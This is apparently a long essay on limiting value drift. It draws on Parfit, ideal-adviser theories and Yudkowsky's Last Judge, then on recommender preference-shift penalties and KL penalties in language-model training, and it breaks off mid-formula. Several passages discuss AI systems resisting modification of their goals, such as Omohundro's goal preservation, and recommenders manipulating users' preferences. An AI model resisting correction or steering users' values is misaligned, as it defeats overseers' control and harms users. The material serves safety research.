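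A story by the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how a change in someone's ideals can look to a person close to them. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He suspects that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife's consent can revoke. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs, and to regard him as a corrupted later self if he loses his ideals. As Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) retells the ending, his ideals fade and he tells her that he releases her from the promise. She thinks that nobody can release her, because the man she made the promise to no longer exists.

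In Derek Parfit's example of the nineteenth-century Russian, the wife can easily tell that her husband's ideals have changed, because he tells her. It is harder for her to decide whether to obey the young man who made her promise never to let him revoke the gift of his land, or the older man who now wants to revoke it. If his early ideals were naive and he has since learned something about what happens to land after such gifts, keeping the promise protects a mistake. In the thought experiment where each pill makes Gandhi more willing to murder, the friend who holds him to a limit has an easier job, because he only has to count the pills Gandhi takes.

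### Steps too small to notice

A moving reference can also fail when nobody's values change. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1994) describes a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he can stay at his current setting or go up by one and receive $10,000, but he can never go back down. He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so he seems to have a good reason to go up every week. After about 19 years he has $10 million, and is in so much pain that he would gladly give it all up to return to 0.

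The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences aren't transitive, so no utility function can represent them. They also needn't change at any point, which is the main difference from Gandhi's case. A friend with unchanging values could make the same choices for him and get the same result.

We can reply that the man is confusing a difference he can't feel with no difference. If $10 million can't compensate him for the pain at step 1,000, and the pain adds up over the steps, then at least one step must add more pain than $10,000 can compensate for. This seems right if pain can be given a numerical value in this way, though he still wouldn't know which step it is.

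Quinn lets the man try out any settings he likes at the start of each week before the dial returns to its place. He learns nothing by comparing this week's setting with next week's, but he can feel how far he has come by comparing this week's with 0. The same applies to testing language models. The test for disposition drift described earlier can detect a change of about 3 points in favourable conditions. A developer who used it only to compare each version with the one before could miss fifty changes of 2 points each, which might add up to 100. Comparing every version with the first would reveal the drift after two changes.

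He could also choose a stopping point in advance, say 200, and keep to it. When he gets there he will still prefer 201, so he has to turn down something he wants. On a common view of rationality that is a mistake, but any agent that stops at a threshold during a gradual change has to do it, unless someone else stops the agent.

### Parfit's cut-off

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) proposes a numerical threshold for a different question, what makes someone the same person over time. One answer starts from direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention, or continuing to have a belief or desire. There may be several thousand of these between a person today and the same person yesterday. Parfit says we can't plausibly define precisely how many are enough, but we can claim there are enough if the number over any day is at least half the number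 that hold over every day in the lives of nearly every actual person. He calls this strong connectedness.

Strong connectedness isn't transitive. Parfit is strongly connected to himself as he was yesterday, and that earlier self was strongly connected to himself the day before, but Parfit is not strongly connected to himself as he was twenty years ago. Being the same person is transitive, so he defines a second relation, psychological continuity, which holds when there is an overlapping chain of strong connections. A test for strong connectedness to one's original self uses that self as a fixed reference, whereas a test for continuity moves the reference forward along the chain.

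A chain of connections can link a person to an earlier self even after most of the original connections are gone, and this can happen quickly. Suppose a normal day preserves 10,000 connections, and an unusual man keeps only 5,000 each day and replaces the rest with new ones. If his losses fall evenly on old and new connections, he passes the test every day, but after a week he has only about 78 of the original 10,000. The chain still makes him the same person. It also makes Armstrong 7 the same person as Armstrong 1, as long as no single step broke too many of the connections. Being the same person as an earlier self is therefore a poor guarantee of sharing that self's values.

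Parfit bases his threshold of half on the number of psychological connections that is normal for people, and he gives no reason to think that losing 49% of them is harmless. The count also treats every connection alike, so forgetting a breakfast counts as much as losing a moral conviction. Parfit says that he would rather have amnesia than surgery that gave him a quite different and obnoxious character, which suggests that some connections matter more to him than others. To turn the count into a preference distance, we would have to leave out the memories, weight the values, and find a new defence for the threshold of half.

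### What vagueness does to a threshold

Suikkanen's *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories* describes a case that helps to test whether a threshold is arbitrary, and so not worth having, if we can't say exactly how much change is too much. A few of someone's cells are replaced with cells like Greta Garbo's, then a few more, until the resulting person is just like Garbo in body and mind. The person at the start is clearly the original, and the person at the end clearly isn't. Parfit says that in the middle we can know all the physical and psychological facts, and that whether this is still the same person is an empty question.

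Epistemicists think there is an answer, because they hold that even vague terms have sharp borders, which we can't discover. Suikkanen notes that Roy Sorensen raised this objection to Parfit's argument in 1988. The dispute makes little difference to someone setting a threshold. Suppose everyone agrees that a person with up to 30% Garbo cells is still the original, and that the cases become unclear after that. A limit of 25% is then safe on both views. Choosing 25% rather than 24% or 26% is a matter of convention, but 80% would be a mistake.

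Several of the Armstrongs abandon a distinction because its boundary is unclear. Armstrong 4 stops distinguishing sentient creatures from other living things, and Armstrong 5 stops distinguishing living things from non-living ones. The commenter bartimaeus objected that an unclear boundary doesn't make all living things equally sentient. If Armstrong 4 had drawn a rough line and kept to it, he would have avoided the later steps.

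Convention can also make a limit easier to keep. Alexander describes playing a computer game late at night when he has work in the morning. At midnight, ten more minutes always seem worth it, and at 12:10 so do another ten. It helps to decide beforehand to stop at midnight, a round number, and to treat the alternative as probably playing all night. Stopping at 12:10 would work almost as well if he could keep to it, but it is harder to see why he would stop then and not at 12:20.

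All of this depends on clear cases at both ends. Almost everyone, including the original Gandhi, agrees that a murderous Gandhi is a bad result, so disagreement about the middle is tolerable. People agree less about whether it is bad for someone to come to care as much about animals as about humans. We can set a stopping point by convention, but we need another way to judge whether the change is for the worse.

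### Zero as the cut-off

Zero is the one cut-off that needs no convention, because an agent that permits no change doesn't have to explain why it stops at 5 points and not 6. Zero is also the same on every scale, which avoids the problem of units. It is the only limit for which fixed and moving references agree, since twenty steps of zero add up to zero.

Omohundro (2008) claims in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems will choose to protect their utility functions from modification unless something explicitly counteracts this tendency. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* illustrates the reasoning with the original murder pill, which would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses the pill because his present goal is never to kill anyone, and he would probably kill people if he wanted to. The same reasoning applies to nearly any goal, because an agent is usually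 less likely to achieve a goal it no longer has.

The argument for goal preservation gives an agent a reason to refuse changes that its present values count as a loss. Most changes are like that, but not all, so the argument doesn't support zero drift. Gandhi has a reason, by his own values, to take the first pill if the money saves enough lives and he can stop there. An agent that expects blackmail might also serve its present goals better by visibly changing them so that it would hate giving in. Omohundro allows that exceptional systems will want to modify their utility functions.

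Jürgen Schmidhuber reached a similar condition in 2009 for the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. According to Wikipedia, he concluded that the machine can rewrite its utility function only if it first proves that the change is useful by its present one. This reference moves, because each rewrite replaces the present function, but the condition might still prevent gradual drift. If the original Gandhi could prove that the first pill would lead to the hundredth, he would refuse it, so perfect foresight makes a moving reference as strict as a fixed one. *Schelling Shifts* gives a reason to doubt that agents will have such foresight, since each version would have to predict how a smarter version will feel about the next change.

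Even a limit of zero change depends on how change is measured. Under best-response distance, an agent could change its mind about everything except its favourite option and stay within the limit. A strict metric would count those changes, but then even swapping two unimportant options would break the limit. An agent under such a limit might also have to avoid any self-improvement that it couldn't prove harmless to its values. Classic arguments for AI risk assume that capable, goal-seeking systems will naturally try to improve themselves, but Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that their incentives are more complicated.

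The main cost of zero drift is that it preserves mistakes. Suppose an agent's starting values are a distance e from the values it should have had, or the ones its designers meant to give it. If it may move up to τ from where it started, the triangle inequality puts its new error between these limits:

e − τ ≤ new error ≤ e + τ

With e = 8 and τ = 5, the error could fall to 3 or rise to 13. With τ = 0, it stays at 8. The error can disappear completely only if τ is at least 8, which would also allow it to double.

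A commenter under *Schelling Shifts* argued that value drift isn't a key problem, because almost any AI will want to avoid it and we don't have to solve it ahead of time. This is reassuring only if the AI's starting values are right, because it would protect wrong ones just as carefully. Another commenter replied that an agent may have to let some values drift to make them consistent with the rest, and that the original values could then be the mistaken ones. The case for a limit of zero is therefore strongest when we have good reason to trust the agent's starting values, though the eighteenth-century man would have said there was good reason to trust his.

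## Arguments that the way values change matters more than how far

Any limit on preference distance, including zero, restricts only the difference between the preferences before and after a change. On a rival view, how the preferences changed matters most. A small change caused by manipulation may be unacceptable even when a much larger one, reached through good reasons, may be acceptable.

### Two people who come to love jazz

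Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, defended this view in 2023 with two examples. Jazz bores Daniel so much that he falls asleep at a concert, but he suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and eventually comes to love it. Elsa also starts out with no appreciation for jazz. She joins a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make every member love it, and she comes to love it too.

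Suppose Daniel and Elsa started with the same preferences and have the same preferences now. Any preference distance gives the same result for both, since it has the same inputs. Adding up the steps along the way doesn't distinguish them either, because they could have warmed to jazz at the same rate. The difference is that Daniel could have stopped at any time, while the cult made it very hard for Elsa to stop.

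The worse of two changes can also be the smaller one. A gambling app might exploit a man's addiction until he ranks gambling above seeing his friends, which reverses one pair in his ranking of his four favourite pastimes. A woman brought up as a racist might spend ten years reading and arguing, and completely reverse her ranking of four civil rights policies. His change has a Kemeny distance of 1 and hers has a distance of 6, so any threshold low enough to forbid his change also forbids hers.

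Ammann calls a value change legitimate or illegitimate depending on how it came about. She borrows the term from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. We can accept an election as legitimate and still dislike the winner. She doesn't ask whether the new values are better, because the change also alters the standard for judging them. *Choosing for changing selves I* describes the same puzzle for someone deciding whether to become a parent, who could use her present values or the ones she expects to have afterwards.

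Ammann suggests two criteria:

- Self-determination: how far the person directs the process herself.
- Course correction: whether she can still slow, stop or redirect it.

Daniel does well on both. Elsa may have gone to the first few meetings freely, but the cult's methods undermined her ability to direct what followed. Ammann's third example, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after an algorithm recommends many videos about it. Nobody coerced Finley, but the algorithm serves a company's interests and may encourage compulsive viewing, so Ammann considers the case ambiguous. She presents her account as a starting point and says that self-determination alone doesn't settle every case.

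One reader objected that some good changes can't safely be stopped halfway, like crossing a hanging bridge. If both the present person and a wiser version of her would endorse such a change, it seems acceptable even though it fails the second criterion. Ammann saw the appeal but doubted that there is a single wiser version to consult. She accepted that her criteria would sometimes rule out good results. For example, they would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out.

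The criteria are also hard to apply to a language model, since its developers direct its retraining and it usually can't stop them. If we took self-determination literally, nearly all retraining would be illegitimate, including retraining that corrects a dangerous mistake. The workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* says instead that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement conflicts with any fixed limit on how far people's values may move.

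### An argument between the first self and the last

In a comment on Armstrong's post about his seven successive selves, Carinthium proposed judging a change in values by the reasons for it. The test is a simulated argument between Armstrong 1 and Armstrong 7. If Armstrong 7 convinces Armstrong 1, Armstrong 7's values count as what Armstrong 1 really wanted. If Armstrong 1 would accept Armstrong 4's values but not Armstrong 7's, the extrapolation goes only as far as Armstrong 1 can be convinced. The test sets no numerical limit, so the values may move a long way if the arguments are good enough.

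Viliam_Bur asked whether being convinced by hypnosis, brainwashing or clever manipulation would count. Armstrong 7's society might regard hypnosis as the ethical way to communicate with lesser beings, because it saves time. Carinthium replied that neither side could use a method the other would see as unfair manipulation if he knew all the facts, and that the simulation would correct false statements. But another commenter, khafra, pointed out that "all the facts" would have to mean all the morally relevant ones, and an AI that could identify those wouldn't need to extrapolate anyone's values.

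Khafra also considered letting the two selves communicate only through written if-then statements with probabilities attached. He wasn't sure that this would prevent hypnosis, or that many racists would change their minds this way.

Viliam_Bur also asked what happens if the two selves accept different rules of argument. Carinthium said that each would use his own rules and Armstrong 1 would presumably remain unconvinced. He was also prepared to accept that a racist might stay a racist. So the starting values stay in place whenever the two selves disagree about what makes an argument good. How well the test protects those values therefore depends on how well the first self argues. Someone who accepts only arguments from scripture may never change, while someone who believes any confident speaker could end up as Armstrong 7.

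### Ideal advisers

Philosophers have debated theories that use a similar relationship, between an actual person and a better-informed version of that person, to explain what is good for someone. According to Loeb (1995), these theories combine the intuition that a person's good is linked to her motivations with the intuition that fully informed motivations are better than uninformed ones.

On a simple full-information view, something is good for you if you would want it with full information. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, illustrates a problem with this view using the example of an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self wants to work on a hard theorem, but this has little to do with what would make the labourer's life good. To avoid this problem, Peter Railton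 proposed in 1986 that your good is what your fully informed self would want your actual self to want, given your actual situation. Philosophers haven't settled whether this works, and Zhuang (2025) presents a new objection in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raised two earlier objections. The first is that learning enough to give a person good advice can move the adviser's values away from hers. A review by Norlin (1995) illustrates this with a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this makes the friends feel. But if the person has no empathy herself, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would like her to.

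Rosati's second objection is that a fully informed adviser may be impossible. To compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with one of stubborn insensitivity, the adviser has to appreciate both from the inside, and appreciating each requires being a certain sort of person. Norlin worries that anyone able to appreciate both would be such a chameleon that they would have no independent personality with which to prefer one.

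Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* summarises a similar argument that David Sobel made in 1994. Suppose the adviser learns about the possible lives by living them one after another. If he remembers them all, he won't experience the later ones as a person with only one life would. If he forgets each life before starting the next, his verdicts from different lives may conflict, and we need some way to weigh them.

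Gwern replies that the adviser need not be infallible, so a few contradictory verdicts are tolerable. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs, using points to resolve ties and circular preferences, and accepting a ranking that is accurate but imprecise. Anton Tupa denies that the adviser has to adopt a life's point of view to judge it. Norlin proposes giving the adviser only as much information as the actual person could take in, which Rosati might accept. This would probably keep the adviser closer to the person, but he would also have less knowledge that she lacks.

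In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati by treating personal ideals as part of what motivates someone. On this view, if the tactless friend wishes she had more empathy, she already has a reason to listen to an adviser who has it. Rosati partly concedes that a fully informed self can have authority for us if it addresses the concerns that made us want better information, even if it isn't the same person in the ordinary sense.

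In a harder case from Shemmer, the adviser undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but doesn't require. He now wants his actual self to convert too, but she has no good reason to. Shemmer therefore requires that advice be justifiable in principle to the actual self. She needn't understand the justification, but someone she reasonably trusts must be able to. This rules out the advice to convert without limiting how far the adviser's values may move. But it also rules out any other advice based on changes the adviser can't publicly justify, and Shemmer concludes that the resulting account of well-being doesn't match our ordinary one.

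### Which ideal self?

Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that there are many ways to idealise a person and no obvious way to choose among them. If an AI's code contained the goal of making paperclips, we could make the AI smarter and check that the goal was still there, but people's values aren't written down anywhere like that. On the theories Carlsmith criticises, a person's idealised attitudes define what is valuable for him, so we can't use his values to check whether the idealisation preserved them.

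Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. He can't explain its appeal, though he says it is a bit like happiness. Carlsmith could create that world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Either galaxy Joe has understood something important or he has become an alien, and Carlsmith doubts that anything determines which.

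He considers three ways to select an idealisation:

- By the facts alone, for example by requiring full information. But people might reach different values by learning the same things in a different order, and facts don't tell us how to resolve conflicts between values.
- By the person's present attitudes. But he may be torn about which procedure to use, and his preferences about procedures could be mistaken too.
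- By his idealised attitudes. This is circular, and it is too easy to satisfy. A procedure that brainwashed him into wanting only paperclips could also make him see the procedure as enlightenment.

The process view needs a way to tell good reasons from manipulation, and it faces the same difficulty. Carlsmith describes a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who knows this could read it voluntarily and stop at any page, so he would seem to meet both of Ammann's criteria. He might still think before reading it that the book would brainwash him, and afterwards that it had opened his eyes.

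Another possible test is whether the persuasion would have worked regardless of its content. This counts against a speaker who can convince people of anything. But people also become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and we don't usually call that manipulation.

David Enoch asked in 2005 why idealisation should matter if it isn't supposed to bring us closer to an independent truth. We charge a watch's battery because we want the watch to show the right time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would not have that reason to charge it. Someone who believes in independent moral truths can say that a good process is one that tends to find them. Others need a different reason to care about the process, such as the importance of people directing their own lives.

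Carlsmith responds by treating ideal selves as possible advisers rather than as a final authority, so choosing which one to follow is partly a decision about who to become. He also expects them to agree on some things, since few of his plausible ideal selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible. We may therefore be able to reject some processes even if we can't identify the best one.

### The last judge

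We could judge the outcome instead of the process. Yudkowsky considered this in his 2004 paper. A "Last Judge", somebody known for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would look at the extrapolated outcome and answer only yes or no before anyone set the AI irrevocably in motion.

Yudkowsky was uneasy about letting people in the past veto the future. He imagines showing Americans of 1800 the country as it was in 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have questioned abolition if it led to that. He expects a good future to contain something that would horrify us too, so horror alone isn't a reason to reject a future.

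The judge can only approve or veto the outcome, because anyone who could keep asking for revisions would be choosing it. If the judge vetoes it, Yudkowsky would allow the programmers perhaps three attempts in total. Picking one of three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, while picking one of sixteen would give them 4. He left open whether a last judge would be necessary.

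The later essay *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* discusses a version in which the judge is also an extrapolated agent. Suppose the designers try to extrapolate a man called Steve but misunderstand what a human mind is, so they extrapolate something else based on his neurons. The resulting mind understands the mistake perfectly, but it also knows that it did not come from a human and feels too uncomfortable about that to veto a human project. Steve would object if he understood the problem, but he doesn't, so nobody vetoes the project.

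Requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that produced him is an obvious safeguard, but it favours minds like "Dave", who approves of a procedure exactly when it produces Dave. Reasonable extrapolations of Steve might all reject a procedure that favours such minds and so fail the requirement, while Dave would pass and represent Steve. The requirement can also exclude any judge who notices a flaw that his own extrapolation shares with the AI's goal.

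Extrapolating the judge further doesn't reliably help. According to the essay, no extrapolation distance is objectively correct, and many mistaken assumptions become more dangerous as the distance grows. An ordinary person, the kind of judge Yudkowsky seems to have had in mind, would avoid the problems with Steve and Dave. But he might reject a good future because it shocked him, or approve a bad one because he didn't understand it.

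Even a good judge's decision might not take effect, because the switch could malfunction or reckless people could remove it. Careful people might also disable it if it kept stopping the launch, a rival team was about to launch something worse, and they wrongly concluded that the switch was broken. The essay doesn't oppose having a last judge. It compares the proposal to a seat belt, which is useful unless the driver thinks it makes every crash safe.

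### What distance can do without a judge

Elsa can't reliably judge what the cult did to her, because she would be judging it with the values it gave her. She may sincerely say that the cult helped her discover jazz. Perrier's systems that can modify their own judges have the same problem.

If we record Elsa's preferences and choose the metric before she joins the cult, we can later measure how far her preferences have moved without asking whether she approves of the change. This works even if the cult kept no record of its methods. It seems to be the best argument for measuring distance, and it depends on keeping the original record as the reference. If we updated the reference after she joined, each comparison would start from preferences the cult had already influenced.

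The argument for measuring distance is weaker when an outsider can judge the process. Elsa's sister, who never joined, may be able to tell that drugs and coercion are involved, and she would learn more from that than from any measure of distance. Distance is more useful when no unaffected outsider is left, for example if one recommendation algorithm has influenced everybody. Even then, somebody has to choose the metric and read Elsa's preferences correctly, and distance loses its advantage if the later Elsa can revise the metric or the stored record of her earlier preferences.

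### Distance as a reason to look closer

We could combine the two approaches by using distance only to decide which changes to investigate:

- If the distance from the original is at most τ, accept the change without a review.
- If the distance is more than τ, accept the change only if the process was legitimate.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 changes come from manipulation. If 60 of those 100 exceed τ, along with 90 of the other 900, reviewers examine 150 cases instead of 1,000 and can catch up to 60 of the manipulated ones. If manipulated changes weren't usually larger than others, and 10% of each kind exceeded τ, reviewers would examine 100 cases and catch at most 10, which is no better on average than picking 100 cases at random.

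This threshold is easier to defend than a limit on change because it depends on two things that can be investigated: how many cases reviewers can handle and how large manipulated changes tend to be. A threshold that is slightly too low causes some unnecessary reviews but doesn't forbid anyone from becoming less racist. The reviewers still need a test of the process that changed the values, and someone with unchanged values to apply it.

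In his paper, Yudkowsky would accept a rule that extrapolates people far enough for their medium-distance wishes to agree, as long as these don't conflict with vetoes from their more distant selves. The rule therefore adjusts the distance until people agree. If this fails, the process runs at most once more, with a different order of evaluation. A last judge checks whether the answer makes sense, partly because agreement might not be a good sign.

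Under the review rule with τ = 3, the woman who gave up her racism would have to explain how she changed her mind, and she probably could. The gambler's change has a distance of only 1, so nobody would investigate it. Random checks on small changes might eventually catch it. A more direct solution is to add a second trigger that ignores distance, such as evidence that a company designed its app to exploit addiction.

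## Simulations that limit how far preferences or policies move

When distance only triggers a review, people still decide whether to accept the change. Developers can also limit the change during training by adding a penalty that grows with distance. Researchers have tried this on the preferences of simulated users, and AI developers routinely do it with the outputs of language models.

### Penalising a recommender for moving its users

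A recommender system that maximises engagement over many visits can increase it by changing its users' tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) trained recommenders on simulated users to test whether a penalty could prevent this. The paper represents a user's preferences at time t as a vector uₜ and each item of content as a vector x, and models engagement as the dot product uₜ · x. In the experiments, preferences are directions on a circle. If all the vectors have length 1, engagement is 1 when an item points in the same direction as the user's preferences, 0 when it is at right angles to them and −1 when it points in the opposite direction.

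At each step, the recommender shows a list of items and the user picks one, usually one with high engagement. The user's preferences then move towards more "convenient" ones, under which they would engage more with the content they have come to expect, without losing too much engagement judged by their current preferences. All users' preferences start near 130°. Carroll and colleagues made users' choices more predictable around two other directions, 80° and 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving preferences towards them.

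The penalty needs a reference point, which Carroll and colleagues call a "safe shift". The starting preferences could serve, but only as a "very crude" reference, since people's tastes change anyway. Their main proposal is the natural shift, which is how the user's preferences would have moved without the recommender. Nobody has data on that, so they approximate it with a recommender that shows random lists. In their simulation, users naturally drifted towards one of the two directions, while the recommenders that maximised engagement pushed them towards the other. A limit measured from the starting preferences, at 130°, would therefore have flagged users whom no recommender had steered.

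The distance between the actual and the safe preferences is

D = Σ average of [xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

where xₜ is the item the user picks. Suppose a recommender has moved a user to 270°, and his preferences would naturally have been at 100°. If he picks an item at 270°, his engagement is 1, but it would have been −0.98 with his natural preferences, so this step adds 1.98 to the distance. If he picks an item at 185°, halfway between, both engagements are 0.09 and the step adds nothing, even though his preferences have moved just as far. The measure leaves out whatever the user thinks about items he doesn't pick.

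Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised recommenders to maximise the sum of three totals: engagement by the user's actual preferences, by his starting preferences and by his natural ones. This is the same as maximising three times the actual engagement minus both distances. So the starting point still counts, as a hedge, but it doesn't define a safe change by itself. Subtracting the reported totals from each other gives these distances, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs:

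| Recommender | Engagement | Distance from starting preferences | Distance from natural shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Looks many steps ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Looks one step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 2.59 | 3.10 |
| Looks many steps ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

For the recommender that looks many steps ahead, the penalty removed most of the distance from the natural shift. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it was about 30%, which a company would probably consider more than slight. The negative distance in the last row means the users' original selves would have enjoyed the chosen items more than the users did. This measure is not a metric, because a metric can't be negative, and a positive distance at one step can cancel a negative one at another.

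A real developer couldn't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict them from 7,500 simulated histories of lists and choices. The penalised recommender still scored better than the unpenalised one when the scores were based on these predictions. But the predictions underestimated the unpenalised recommender's distance from the natural shift, giving 3.53 when the true distance was 8.58, so a developer with a threshold of 5 would have approved it. The paper suggests flagging any recommender whose shifts differ a lot from the safe ones, but sets no threshold. We can't use the results to estimate how much real recommenders change people, because the researchers designed the environment so that manipulation would be rewarded.

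Later work has tried other ways of setting the limit. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), simulated users can protect themselves by changing how often they click. Users with a fixed clicking rate drifted furthest from their innate opinion, and users who steadily clicked less returned to it. Users who adapted their rate finished within that run's limit of 0.1 from their innate opinion, but they could exceed it along the way because they adjusted only after each block of eight steps. *Constructive Alignment* proposes capping an AI's influence, relative to a baseline policy, both at each step and in total. With a cap of 1 per step and 5 in total, an AI could take five steps of size 1 or fifty of size 0.1 before it had to stop. The total cap prevents many small steps from adding up to a large change, as Gandhi's hundred pills did, but someone still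 has to choose the baseline.

### Which preferences should the AI serve?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, generalise the problem to any AI that can affect the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. An ordinary Markov decision process has a single reward function. Theirs, a dynamic-reward MDP, also keeps track of the person's cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects how he evaluates the AI's actions, such as beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the state of the world:

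T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the chance that the state becomes s′ and the person becomes θ′ after action a. By their definition, an AI influences someone if the probabilities of the paths θ could take differ at all from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. The reference is again the natural shift.

In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob in his natural state gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to being shown conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 to seeing more and −100 to being left alone. If the AI then leaves him alone for a step, he returns to his natural state. The paper compares eight objectives the AI could have, and this is how they score two policies over three steps:

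| Objective | Preferences that evaluate each action | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at that moment | 100 | 30 |
| Final reward | The ones he ends up with | 300 | 30 |
| Initial reward | The ones he starts with | −300 | 30 |
| Natural shifts reward | The ones he would have had without the AI | −300 | 30 |
| Myopic reward | Bob's at that moment, counting only the next step | −100 | 10 |
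| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at that moment, with no influence allowed | Ruled out | 30 |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers choose | −300 or 300 | 30 or −300 |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could have, none of which may fare worse than if the AI did nothing | Ruled out | Allowed |

With real-time reward, the first conspiracy theory gives a reward of -100 and the next two give +100 each, so converting Bob gives more reward than leaving him alone. Over only two steps, converting him would total 0 and leaving him alone would total 20, so a shorter horizon protects him. It doesn't protect everyone, because an AI that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait and lose the user's trust later.

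Carroll and colleagues argue that Bob can't rescue real-time reward by giving conversion much less than −100, even if conversion is that bad for him. The converted Bob could then raise his own numbers to make conversion worthwhile again, and neither Bob would have a reason to stop adjusting his numbers.

Five of the eight objectives clearly leave Bob alone, which seems right. But Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10; when energised, she rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100. The objectives that protect Bob also leave Diana on the couch. Any rule that depends only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike, just as any preference distance gives the same result for Daniel and Elsa.

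An objective can protect someone's starting preferences and still move him away from them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. An AI that maximises initial reward encourages him to write because he values being a poet so highly at the start, and it keeps him writing even though the later Derek gives every step a reward of −10. The natural shifts objective does the same. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, maximising initial reward means showing him more conspiracy content, and converting him back if he ever recovers.

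Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. ParetoUD allows influence when every version of the person agrees it is an improvement, but in both Bob's and Diana's cases it permits the AI only to do nothing. The examples are tiny and their payoffs are invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often. They also assume that the AI knows every reward function the person could have and how its actions would change them. Learning these would also be difficult, and wouldn't settle whether the AI should nudge Diana.

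### The KL penalty

AI developers use a distance limit of a simpler kind when they train language models by reinforcement learning. The model tries to earn a high reward, often from a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. To stop the language model from changing too much, many developers subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, the comparison of probability distributions described earlier:

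average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

π is the current model, π₀ is the model before this stage of training, and KL is an average over prompts. If nothing else restricts the model, the best policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the model originally gives two responses equally often, and they earn rewards of 1 and 0.

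| β | Chance of the rewarded response | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.69 |

Like the coefficients in the penalties on side effects, β sets how heavily distance is penalized but does not cap it. With β = 1, raising the reward from 1 to 10 has the same effect as cutting β to 0.1. A value of β can therefore be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards, which is the same problem of units as before. The reference π₀ is fixed within one stage of training, but it moves if the developer starts the next stage from the latest model and uses that model as the new π₀.

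The KL penalty applies to the distribution of a model's outputs. A model that switches from English to French has a large KL divergence from the original, though its preferences may be unchanged. If a model came to pursue a different goal but gave the same answers to the training prompts, the divergence on those prompts would be zero.

A small average can also hide a complete reversal. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 asks the model to help hide a dangerous fault in a product. The original model refuses 99% of the time and the new one only 1% of the time. The divergence on that question is

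0.99 × ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5

If nothing else has changed, the average over all prompts is 0.000045. Now suppose the model still refuses as before, but starts 60% of its replies with "Hello" and 40% with "Hi", when it used to start half with each. The average is then 0.020, about 450 times as large. Any threshold that allowed the new greeting would also allow the new answer about the fault.

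Developers estimate the average from a sample of prompts, and a sample of 10,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including the question about the fault. If the question did come up in training, the penalty on it would be large. The greater danger is that training on other prompts reverses the answer as a side effect, and the penalty on those prompts doesn't measure that change.

### When more reward makes the model worse

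The best-known attempt to find out how far a model can safely move is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. As they optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the KL divergence from the original model kept growing.

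They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves, where a and b depend on the proxy:

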